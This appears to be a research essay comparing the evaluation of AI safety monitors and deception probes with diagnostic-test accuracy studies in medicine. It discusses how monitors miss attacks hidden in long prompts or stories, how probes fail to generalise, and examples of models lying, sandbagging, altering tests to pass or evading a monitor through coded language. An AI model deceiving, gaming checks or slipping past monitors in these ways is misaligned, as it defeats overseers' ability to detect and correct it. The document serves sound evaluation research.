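The easiest way to estimate a test's accuracy is to try it on people who plainly have the disease and people who plainly don't, but the estimate is usually too high. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical evaluation of a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who almost certainly isn't. The test would appear less accurate in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy and the test has much less to detect.

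Epidemiologists call the clinic study a two-gate design, because cases and non-cases enter it by different routes. In a single-gate design, everyone enters by the same route, such as seeing a doctor about the same symptoms, and researchers find out afterwards who had the disease. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* distinguishes two-gate studies whose controls are healthy from those whose controls have another illness. It warns that sensitivity may come out too high if all the cases are quite sick, and specificity if all the controls are quite healthy.

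Many tests of monitors are two-gate studies, which take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, often a set of everyday chatbot conversations. Questions about recipes and homework are like the healthy controls in a clinical study. A student's question about how a famous computer virus spread is more like a patient with a different illness, since it shares many features with the requests the monitor should catch.

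### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Around 1970 doctors hoped that measuring it would reveal bowel cancer early. In 1978 the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start, and CEA was one of their two main examples. They blamed the early studies for including too narrow a range of patients and healthy people, and for not keeping the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis. Usher-Smith and colleagues credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing the range problem, which later writers named spectrum bias.

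In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975) measured CEA in blood samples from 956 elderly residents of Busselton, Western Australia, who had not been selected for illness. They then followed the residents' health records for four years. Of the 44 people with a positive result, six died of a cancer linked to CEA. Of the 912 with a negative result, 18 developed one. The test was therefore positive for 6 of the 24 people with these cancers, or 25%. Fifteen of the 44 people with a positive result were heavy smokers, and smoking can raise CEA without any cancer.

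Some of those 24 cancers may not have existed when the residents gave blood, so 25% may understate the test's sensitivity. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* used blood that people had given before doctors diagnosed their bowel cancer, and grouped the cancers by the time from blood sample to diagnosis. With the same cut-off as in Busselton, CEA detected 25% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the sample and 3% of those diagnosed three to four years after it. Specificity was 95% and 93% respectively. Halving the cut-off raised sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year to 57.5%, but about one in five people without cancer then tested positive.

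### How much the design flatters a test

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites two attempts to measure the effect of study design, by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and by Rutjes and colleagues (2006). Both teams gathered many studies of the same tests and compared the ones that had a particular design fault with the ones that didn't. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

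$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

In 218 evaluations of tests, Lijmer's team found that studies comparing diseased people with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio to 48 is equivalent to raising both sensitivity and specificity to about 87%.

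Rutjes's team analysed 487 studies and found a larger but much less certain effect. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high, but there were only five such studies, on two tests, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The exaggeration was large for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

Enrolling patients selectively, instead of taking everyone who came, was a milder fault. It was associated with ratios 1.5 times as high, perhaps because researchers left out complicated patients. The equivalent for a monitor is a test set of transcripts that were easy to label.

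Selection can also make a test look less accurate. Ratios were half as high in studies that enrolled people because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that enrolled people because of their symptoms. Rutjes's team suspected that the most obvious cases and non-cases had never been sent for the test. Something similar should happen to the second monitor in a two-stage system, which reads only the conversations that the first monitor could not clear. It will probably look less accurate than a monitor tested on all traffic.

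The effect can also be negligible. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of nine studies, repeated its analysis without the four that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. In the remaining five, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 99%, much as before. The test detects genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium, which people without tuberculosis should lack whether they are healthy or have another illness. But the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so an analysis of five studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

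The size of the effect varies so much between tests that no fixed correction works for studies that overstate accuracy. It is better to measure the effect on the test in question. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* describes a simple way to do this for Covid antibody tests. The researchers calculated accuracy on a random sample of the population, then again after removing 241 people with intermediate antibody levels, which left 615 clear-cut cases. A monitor's developer could do the same with any test set in which human labellers recorded how sure they were.

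### A worked example

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of blatant harmful requests and 60% of subtle ones. If a share $b$ of the harmful requests are blatant, its sensitivity is

$$0.99\,b + 0.60\,(1 - b)$$

Suppose also that it flags 0.1% of everyday harmless requests and 10% of hard ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. The table gives its overall error rates for different mixes.

| Mix | Calculation | Result |
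|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten harmful requests are blatant | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% | Sensitivity 95.1% |
| Two in ten harmful requests are blatant | 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 60% | Sensitivity 67.8% |
| One harmless request in 100 is hard | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% | False positive rate 0.2% |
| One harmless request in two is hard | 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% | False positive rate 5.05% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row, but the monitor misses about 5% of harmful requests in one mix and 32% in another, and its false positive rate differs by a factor of 25. A general chatbot might have the third row's mix, and a product for hospital pharmacists might have the fourth's. In the third row, hard requests make up only 1% of the harmless traffic but cause half of the false alarms.

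A developer can control the mix of clear-cut and difficult cases in a test set, but not once the monitor is in use. People who know that a monitor is running have a reason to avoid blatant wording, though many may not bother. The mix can also change over time.

The separate rates for blatant and subtle requests are therefore more useful than the total, because anyone with a different mix of requests can put their own shares into the formula. This works only if they define the two categories as the study did, and if the people who sort the requests don't see the monitor's scores. If a researcher calls a request subtle because the monitor missed it, the monitor will do badly on subtle requests by definition.

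### Deception probes on constructed cases

An early test of probes for deception used fairly clear-cut cases and very clear-cut controls. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of short exchanges with the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one exchange of each pair, the user told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The researchers inserted the same true fact as the model's reply to both, so none of the examples contained a lie. The probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of exchange using the model's activations at layer 22 of 80.

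They then tested the probe on the model's own replies in four situations, averaging the probe's score over the tokens of each reply. GPT-4o graded the replies in the first three situations, and a program graded those in the fourth from the model's written reasoning.

| Situation | Honest | Ambiguous | Deceptive | AUC, honest against deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who has a reason to lie | 84 | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
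| Reporting an illegal insider trade to a manager | 669 | 324 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering the manager's direct question about the trade | 24 | 2 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Deliberately failing some exam questions, as instructed | 511 | 64 | 420 | 0.983 |

These figures are impressive for a probe trained on nothing like the test situations, but they exclude the ambiguous replies, which were 14% of the total and 24% of the reports to the manager. A report counted as ambiguous if, for example, the model mentioned a tip or a rumour without admitting to inside information. Such replies are difficult cases, like the women in the first days of pregnancy, and a monitor in use would have to score them too.

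Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers chose Alpaca over a collection of real conversations because its replies were unlikely to involve deception, which makes them the equivalent of healthy controls in a medical study. Honest replies in the four test situations, where a lie would be tempting, scored much higher than the Alpaca replies, and many passed the threshold, so the probe's false positive rate on them was well above 1%. The researchers suspect that the probe partly detects whether the situation relates to deception, and not only whether the reply is deceptive.

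The result was also fragile. When the researchers moved the probe two layers later, it caught almost none of the deceptive replies about insider trading at the 1% threshold, although it still ranked deceptive replies above honest ones reasonably well. They concluded that performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence, and noted that the lies in their tests were generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript.

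Researchers have since tried lie detectors on a wider range of lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors tested on the benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. One possible explanation was that the detectors had been trained on lies the model had not written itself. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues got open models to lie in 12 settings, for instance by pretending to be bad at chess or agreeing with a user's mistake. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

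Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included. On the other types, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not help. Detection did transfer between superficially similar lies. For example, a detector that had learned to spot one kind of feigned inability also spotted feigned weakness at chess. Some of the drop may come from doubtful labels, about a quarter of which changed when GPT-5 rechecked them.

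Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did well on the wider range, reaching an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training. But in many of these settings the pressure to lie was written in the prompt, so the transcript contained strong clues. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, compared prompted lies with lies that came from training. They trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Larger models made better detectors of prompted lies, but every detector that used activations or the model's output probabilities did much worse on lies that came from training. A detector's accuracy on prompted lies may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the unprompted lies that developers worry about most.

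The choice of honest controls can be just as misleading. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes meant to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from a numerical summary of a model's text. The probes had learned to recognise which model was writing, so they caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models but only 2% when the honest and sandbagged text came from the same model.

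### Leaving out a whole dataset

A developer can test how a monitor handles unfamiliar material by withholding an entire source of data from its training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary emails and questions, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read.

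The usual procedure is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles together the data from all the datasets, divides it into five parts, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUC of 0.996 this way. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the probe is trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, the AUC fell 8.4 points to 0.912. On three other models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

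The averages hide large differences between datasets and between models. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on each source when it had trained on that source and when it hadn't. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Among ordinary business emails from the company Enron, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the simple questions in the Dolly dataset, which it hadn't seen either. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection and 43% of those in HarmBench. The results for a probe on one model also didn't predict how a probe on another would do. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, and the one on a small Qwen model caught none.

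The 8.4-point drop probably overstates how much worse the probe ranks prompts within any one dataset. Eleven datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin had to pool the scores from all the rounds. Each round trained a different probe, and the best threshold varied widely between them. Pooling scores that are on different scales lowers the AUC even if each probe ranks well. However, a developer using one fixed threshold would face the same inconsistency, so the problem isn't purely statistical.

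Harder cases may explain the drop, but the probe may also have learned to recognise the datasets. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and for most datasets, knowing the source is enough to tell whether a prompt is harmful. This is the same kind of fault as the processing differences in the ovarian cancer data, and medical writers would not normally call it a spectrum effect. Recognising the datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier ignore the source of its data, and none closed the gap.

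Leave-one-dataset-out testing is similar to trying a blood test at a hospital that played no part in developing it. It is quick for a probe, which trains in minutes, and it gives a lower, more believable estimate of accuracy than cross-validation. It does not measure accuracy in use, because real traffic is not a random draw from public datasets. If the datasets resemble one another more than they resemble real traffic, even the lower estimate will be too high.

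### Google's tests of its Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deliberately chose the changes in population that they expected to matter. They built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts wrote or labelled short attacks and harmless requests that resembled them, such as a question about how criminals broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Other test sets contained conversations over several turns, prompts padded with code to as much as a million tokens, and disguised attacks.

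The table gives the error rates for a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a monitor.

| Test set | Similar inputs in the probes' training? | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: everyday short requests | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
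| False alarms: short harmless security requests | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms: very long everyday coding prompts | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks that emerge over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
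| Missed: attacks in known jailbreak formats | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

If tested only on short prompts, the linear probe would have seemed slightly worse than the others. But it missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because averaging diluted the signal. The selected probe instead uses the highest score from any ten-token window. Another probe learned to handle long prompts by training on them, which took 22 times as much compute.

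Harmless requests about security caused about ten times as many false alarms as everyday requests did for the selected probe, and about 47 times as many for prompted Gemini. But elaborate attacks are not always harder for the monitor to detect. The selected probe missed fewer short attacks when they were put into known jailbreak formats than when they were left plain, perhaps because the formats are themselves conspicuous. A researcher who uses jailbreaks as the "hard" cases could therefore overestimate the monitor's accuracy.

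Kramár and colleagues also combine all nine error rates into one weighted figure, which is 2.6% for the selected probe. A false alarm on everyday traffic counts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable for a product with a huge number of harmless users. The 2.6% is therefore not the share of attacks the probe misses, which was 42.5% for attacks in story form.

Some of the rates are also imprecise. Every percentage for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably held 61 conversations, and 11.5% would be seven false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of 61 runs from about 6% to 22%. The test sets also don't show how common each kind of input is in real traffic, which a developer would need to know to calculate a single sensitivity for the intended use.

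### Guardrail products and biology tasks

Companies that build on somebody else's model often buy or download a ready-made monitor, and they usually have little independent evidence about it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five such products with a benchmark called BELLS. It has 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions that apply a jailbreak technique to such prompts. GPT-4 and then human reviewers sorted the plain prompts into harmless, borderline and harmful, and the reviewers had to agree before a prompt could count as borderline or harmful. Because the benchmark varies both the level of harm and the presence of a jailbreak, it can show which of the two a monitor responds to.

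Two products responded almost entirely to the jailbreak rather than to the harmful request. LLM Guard caught about 80% of harmful requests in jailbreak form and 0.2% of those that asked directly. Prompt Guard caught 55% and 5%, respectively. (The paper's main table seems to have these two columns swapped, because its breakdown by type of harm matches the lower figures for direct requests.) GPT-4, given a short prompt asking whether the request was harmful, caught 87% of harmful requests in either form and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts.

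The comparison is somewhat unfair to products that were not designed to detect every kind of harmful input. Fomin found that a detector from ProtectAI, the company behind LLM Guard, caught 0% of plain harmful requests, but describes it as a dedicated detector of prompt injections. Still, a customer who read only that LLM Guard catches 80% of jailbreaks might reasonably expect it to flag a direct request for a bomb recipe.

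Even the general models' detection rates varied by type of harm. GPT-4 caught all direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of harmful requests for expert advice, where no monitor reached 50%. These rates are rough because each category had only about 30 prompts, and they apply to models from 2024 and early 2025.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (August 2026) reports a test on difficult cases. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave six openly available monitors 33 tasks with a concealed biological danger and 40 legitimate research tasks, along with the data files. Each monitor judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

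Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the dangerous tasks, more than any other monitor, but it also flagged 55% of the legitimate ones. Nemotron flagged 9% of the dangerous tasks and 12% of the legitimate ones. Shieldstral, a new monitor from the French company Mistral, gave legitimate tasks a higher average score (0.072) than dangerous ones (0.005), the reverse of what it should do. Its AUC was 0.41, worse than guessing. The legitimate tasks that most monitors flagged tended to involve a well-known disease or hazard, such as malaria or *Salmonella*.

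Llama Guard 4's 76% may be partly luck. It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate tasks and 3 times to dangerous ones. It usually labeled the dangerous tasks it caught as misuse of a code interpreter, probably because the prompt contained a script or a data file. A monitor that flags most prompts with data files will catch many of the dangerous tasks in this set, but it will also have a very high false alarm rate because the legitimate tasks have data files too.

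The monitors might do better on ordinary traffic than these results suggest. LatchBio chose dangerous tasks that looked routine and legitimate ones that often sounded alarming, so both groups were much harder than average. Some of the monitors had never trained on raw gene sequences, and one produced gibberish when given them. A test set of only difficult cases underestimates ordinary accuracy, just as a set of only easy cases overestimates it. This test is still suitable for the narrower question of whether such a monitor could stop a skilled biologist who disguises a request, and on this evidence it could not.

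### Bias or real variation

Medical researchers disagree about what to call this variation, and the disagreement affects how they report accuracy. The term "spectrum bias" implies that the correct figure is the test's accuracy in the people for whom it is intended, and that a study of other people produces a wrong one. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because, in their view, a test's accuracy actually differs between groups, and a correct measurement in one group is not an error.

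Their argument starts from the fact that most diseases vary in severity. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose passes a certain level, and a slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to that level. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many people are near the diagnostic level. In their simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by as much as 30% as the disease became more or less common, even though the test stayed the same. In one example, a test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when the cases come from a hospital clinic and the controls from another department. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one patient in ten with the relevant symptoms has the disease, a doctor who relies on the first pair of figures would expect 78% of positive results to be correct, when only 50%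 would be.

The example matters for monitors because developers may correct only for how rare misuse is. The formula for positive predictive value makes that correction, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Harmfulness comes in degrees too, and requests in real traffic may be closer to the borderline than those in the test set.

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines a spectrum effect as a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It calls the effect a spectrum bias only when the likelihood ratios also differ, so that the same result means something different in each group. In a study of cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, a woman's age produced a spectrum effect but no bias, whereas her result on a test for human papillomavirus produced a bias.

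Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 2% for one group of customers, and a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 4% for another. The positive likelihood ratio is 20 in both groups, so if misuse is equally common in them, a reviewer can treat their alerts the same way. However, the developer can't give the absence of an alert the same weight in both groups, because the monitor misses 60% of harmful requests in the first and 20% in the second.

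On the bias view, a developer should sample the intended population and may then publish one sensitivity and one false positive rate, provided the intended-use statement accompanies them. On the effect view, these two figures still aren't enough, because they wouldn't apply to a customer with a different mix of users. Usher-Smith and colleagues want researchers to report enough about subgroups for readers to judge how far accuracy varies. The effect view seems the better guide for monitors, since one monitor may serve both schoolchildren and security professionals, and attackers can change how they ask. But developers would still need to sample the intended population, as on the bias view, because they can't calculate overall rates from subgroup rates without knowing how large each subgroup is.

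Subgroup reporting will be harder for monitors than for cancer tests. Oncologists have agreed on stages for most tumours, so a reader knows roughly what a sensitivity for stage I disease means. There seems to be no agreed scale for how blatant a harmful request is, so developers may disagree about which cases are subtle and which are obvious.

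## Studies of how the correct answers are decided

An accuracy study scores a test against a reference standard, which is itself sometimes wrong. Sherwin (2022) took up this problem in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* because of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies. Researchers had scored the scan against agreed clinical criteria, which an earlier study had found to be 83% sensitive and 95% specific. Whenever the scan was right and the criteria were wrong, the researchers counted an error against the scan.

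Monitors have the same problem, because a person or another AI model has to decide which conversations in the test set are harmful. Experts often disagree about such decisions. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% among people interpreting satellite images.

### How errors in the reference standard change the result

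Sherwin derives the sensitivity that a test will appear to have if the test and the reference standard make their mistakes independently. For a monitor $M$, a reference standard $R$ and a prevalence $p$, with Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{p\,\text{Se}_R\,\text{Se}_M + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp}_R)(1-\text{Sp}_M)}{p\,\text{Se}_R + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp}_R)}$$

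The denominator is the share of all conversations that the reference standard labels harmful, whether or not the label is correct. The numerator is the share of all conversations that the reference standard labels harmful and the monitor also flags.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the monitor and the reference standard are each 90% sensitive and 98% specific. The reference standard labels 108 conversations as harmful, of which 90 are harmful and 18 are harmless. On average, the monitor flags 81 of the 90 and 0.36 of the 18. It therefore appears to catch about 75% of harmful conversations (81.36 of 108), when it actually catches 90%. Even a perfect monitor would appear to catch only 83%, because it would correctly leave the 18 harmless ones unflagged.

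The error grows as harm becomes rarer. If 1% of conversations are harmful, the same monitor appears to catch 29.5% of them, because the harmless conversations that the reference standard wrongly labels harmful outnumber the harmful ones it labels correctly by more than two to one. When a developer measures a low sensitivity on representative traffic, the cause may therefore be errors in the labels, even if the monitor is good.

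Sherwin also reverses the calculation to recover a test's true accuracy. In his example, a test appears to be 76% sensitive and 80% specific. If the reference standard is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard is 75% sensitive and 90% specific, they are 85% and 100%. The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the reference standard's accuracy, and developers rarely seem to publish such an estimate for their labels.

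It also depends on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. A harmless question that mentions a poison might mislead both a hurried labeller and a monitor. If the monitor and the reference standard are wrong about exactly the same conversations, they always agree and the monitor appears perfect. Foody simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, at a prevalence of 10%, and scored it against a reference standard that was right 90% of the time. "Shared errors" in the table means the classifier also made every mistake the reference standard made.

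| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Apparent values, independent errors | 50% | 79% | 35% |
| Apparent values, shared errors | 94% | 89% | 65% |

Even a partial overlap between a test's results and those of the reference test can make the test look more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96%, because its results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

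Correcting for an imperfect reference standard makes the estimate worse when the test and the reference standard share some of the same errors. Applied to the last row of Foody's results, Sherwin's correction gives a sensitivity of 180%. A researcher can tell from this impossible figure that the errors were not independent, but with fewer shared errors the corrected figure could be wrong and still believable.

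### Incorporation bias

Errors in a test and its reference standard are almost certain to overlap if the test helped to set the standard. This is called incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the decision to operate on the shunt, and clinicians often use these scans to make that decision. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research on how well police officers recognise people impaired by drugs. The studies used the field sobriety test both as part of the procedure under evaluation and as the standard for who was impaired.

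The bias can also favour an older test over a new one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborn babies. In ten of them, the marker used for comparison, such as C-reactive protein, was also part of the reference standard. A developer would make the same mistake if it compared a new probe with its existing text classifier on labels that the classifier had helped to produce.

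The usual risk with monitors is that the language model being tested, or a similar one, also wrote the labels. Suppose the labelling model labels every question about lethal doses as harmful. A monitor trained on its labels will learn to flag nurses who ask about overdoses, and those alerts will be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same model. As with the ovarian cancer samples, testing on held-back data won't reveal the mistake.

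Two of the evaluations described earlier have some of this risk. Zhang and colleagues scored Claude's assessments of its own conversations against a stronger AI classifier, so the 78% sensitivity is too high if both misjudge the same kinds of conversation. In the BELLS benchmark, GPT-4 helped label the plain prompts and was later one of the monitors tested. Human reviewers checked its labels, which probably removed much of the bias, but people who see a suggested label may tend to accept it.

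A developer can measure the problem by having people label a random sample of conversations without seeing the monitor's scores or the model's labels. This blinding is a basic precaution in medicine too, but only 2 of the 18 sepsis studies reported whether they used it.

### Whether a model is being deceptive

People who label jailbreaks and misuse can at least read the text they are judging, but deception also depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of deception they can label with confidence, and that this is the main obstacle to building detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

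Much deceptive behaviour needs no such intention. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and whine when it doesn't need to go out. The owner wrongly believes that it does, but the dog may only have learned that whining works. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably showing a conditioned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably showing one too.

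Their harder example is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same either way, so a researcher who has only the summaries can't tell whether a deception detector should flag them.

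Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false reply should be labelled deceptive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". The model may therefore have been playing a part, without trying to deceive anyone. The insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha.

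In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to make a weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then frequently added that it had answered wrongly on purpose. Smith and colleagues think it was more likely trying to refuse within the required format than lying for a good reason.

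A prompt may also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish in one conversation that a model knows a fact, then say the model is lying when it contradicts that fact in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas it almost always dropped the characters in the MASK prompts when told to stop role-playing. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the system prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was sincere when it said it was Qwen.

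Zoologists face similar questions about animals, but they have more evidence. They can often infer what an animal believes from what it wants and does. Animals reliably want food, safety and mates, while nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants. People also reveal what they believe when their actions contradict their words, but a model that only converses has no other actions to compare with its words.

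Looking inside a model may not settle whether it is deceptive in the way that looking at tissue can settle a diagnosis. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) warns that deception may not be a single thing that can be found there. Some models have an internal direction that reliably triggers refusal, but deception may be spread over many processes that also do other things. The paper uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the University is, as if it were a separate building.

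### Ways around the problem, and the case for optimism

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find a weakness in each. Two of them, reading labels from a model's written reasoning and training a known belief into a model, have been studied in enough experiments to be discussed separately below.

A third approach is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Researchers can produce such statements much more easily than strategic deception, and a model that deceives by lying must make them. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it isn't obvious whether a line spoken in role-play counts as a falsehood.

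Researchers could also study deception that arises without prompting, for example when a coding agent alters a test so that its program passes. An agent's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than conversation is. But odd behaviour in real tasks can have many innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these tasks at all. The remaining option is to develop detectors on simple lies and hope that they work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but object that nobody could show it and that a developer would want evidence before halting a product because a detector had fired.

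Some researchers who build lie detectors agree with most of this but remain optimistic, mainly because they think looking for statements a model believes are false will work. They argue that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that knowing when it has said something it believes is false is useful whatever its motive. This is persuasive for ordinary facts, such as the capital of a country, but less so for a model's statements about its own goals, which developers would most like to check.

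Another reply is that the distinction between role-play and real deception may mean little for a language model, because its helpful assistant character may be just the most probable of many it can produce. On this view, developers need to know whether the model would drop a deceptive role once the stakes were real, and that is hard to test without creating real stakes.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, point out that the required standard of proof depends on how a detector is used. A detector that helps auditors find bad behaviour can be scored on whether the behaviour occurred, regardless of what the model believes. But a developer who wants to state with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal needs test cases in which what the model believes is known for certain. Smith and colleagues say that the difficulties of obtaining such cases are not insurmountable.

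### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, because complicated deception still seems to require reasoning in words.

However, the method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't put it into words. A detector that correctly flagged such deception would be marked as giving a false positive, while one that only reacted to talk of deception would score perfectly. Future models might also learn to keep evidence of deception out of their reasoning, or might reason without words.

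Cooney and colleagues' experiment shows how such labels can favour detectors that read a model's reasoning. Before testing detectors on the models they had trained to lie, they discarded any transcript whose reasoning contained no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then compared four detectors by balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.5). GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82. Two activation probes scored 0.65 and 0.52, and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions scored 0.50.

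The researchers attribute part of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead to their selection method, which kept only cases that a reader of the reasoning could recognise. This is close to incorporation bias, since the judge and the reference standard used the same evidence. GPT-5.5 had also lightly edited the transcripts used to train the lying models, which may have made those models' reasoning easier for a related model to follow. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lead either factor explains.

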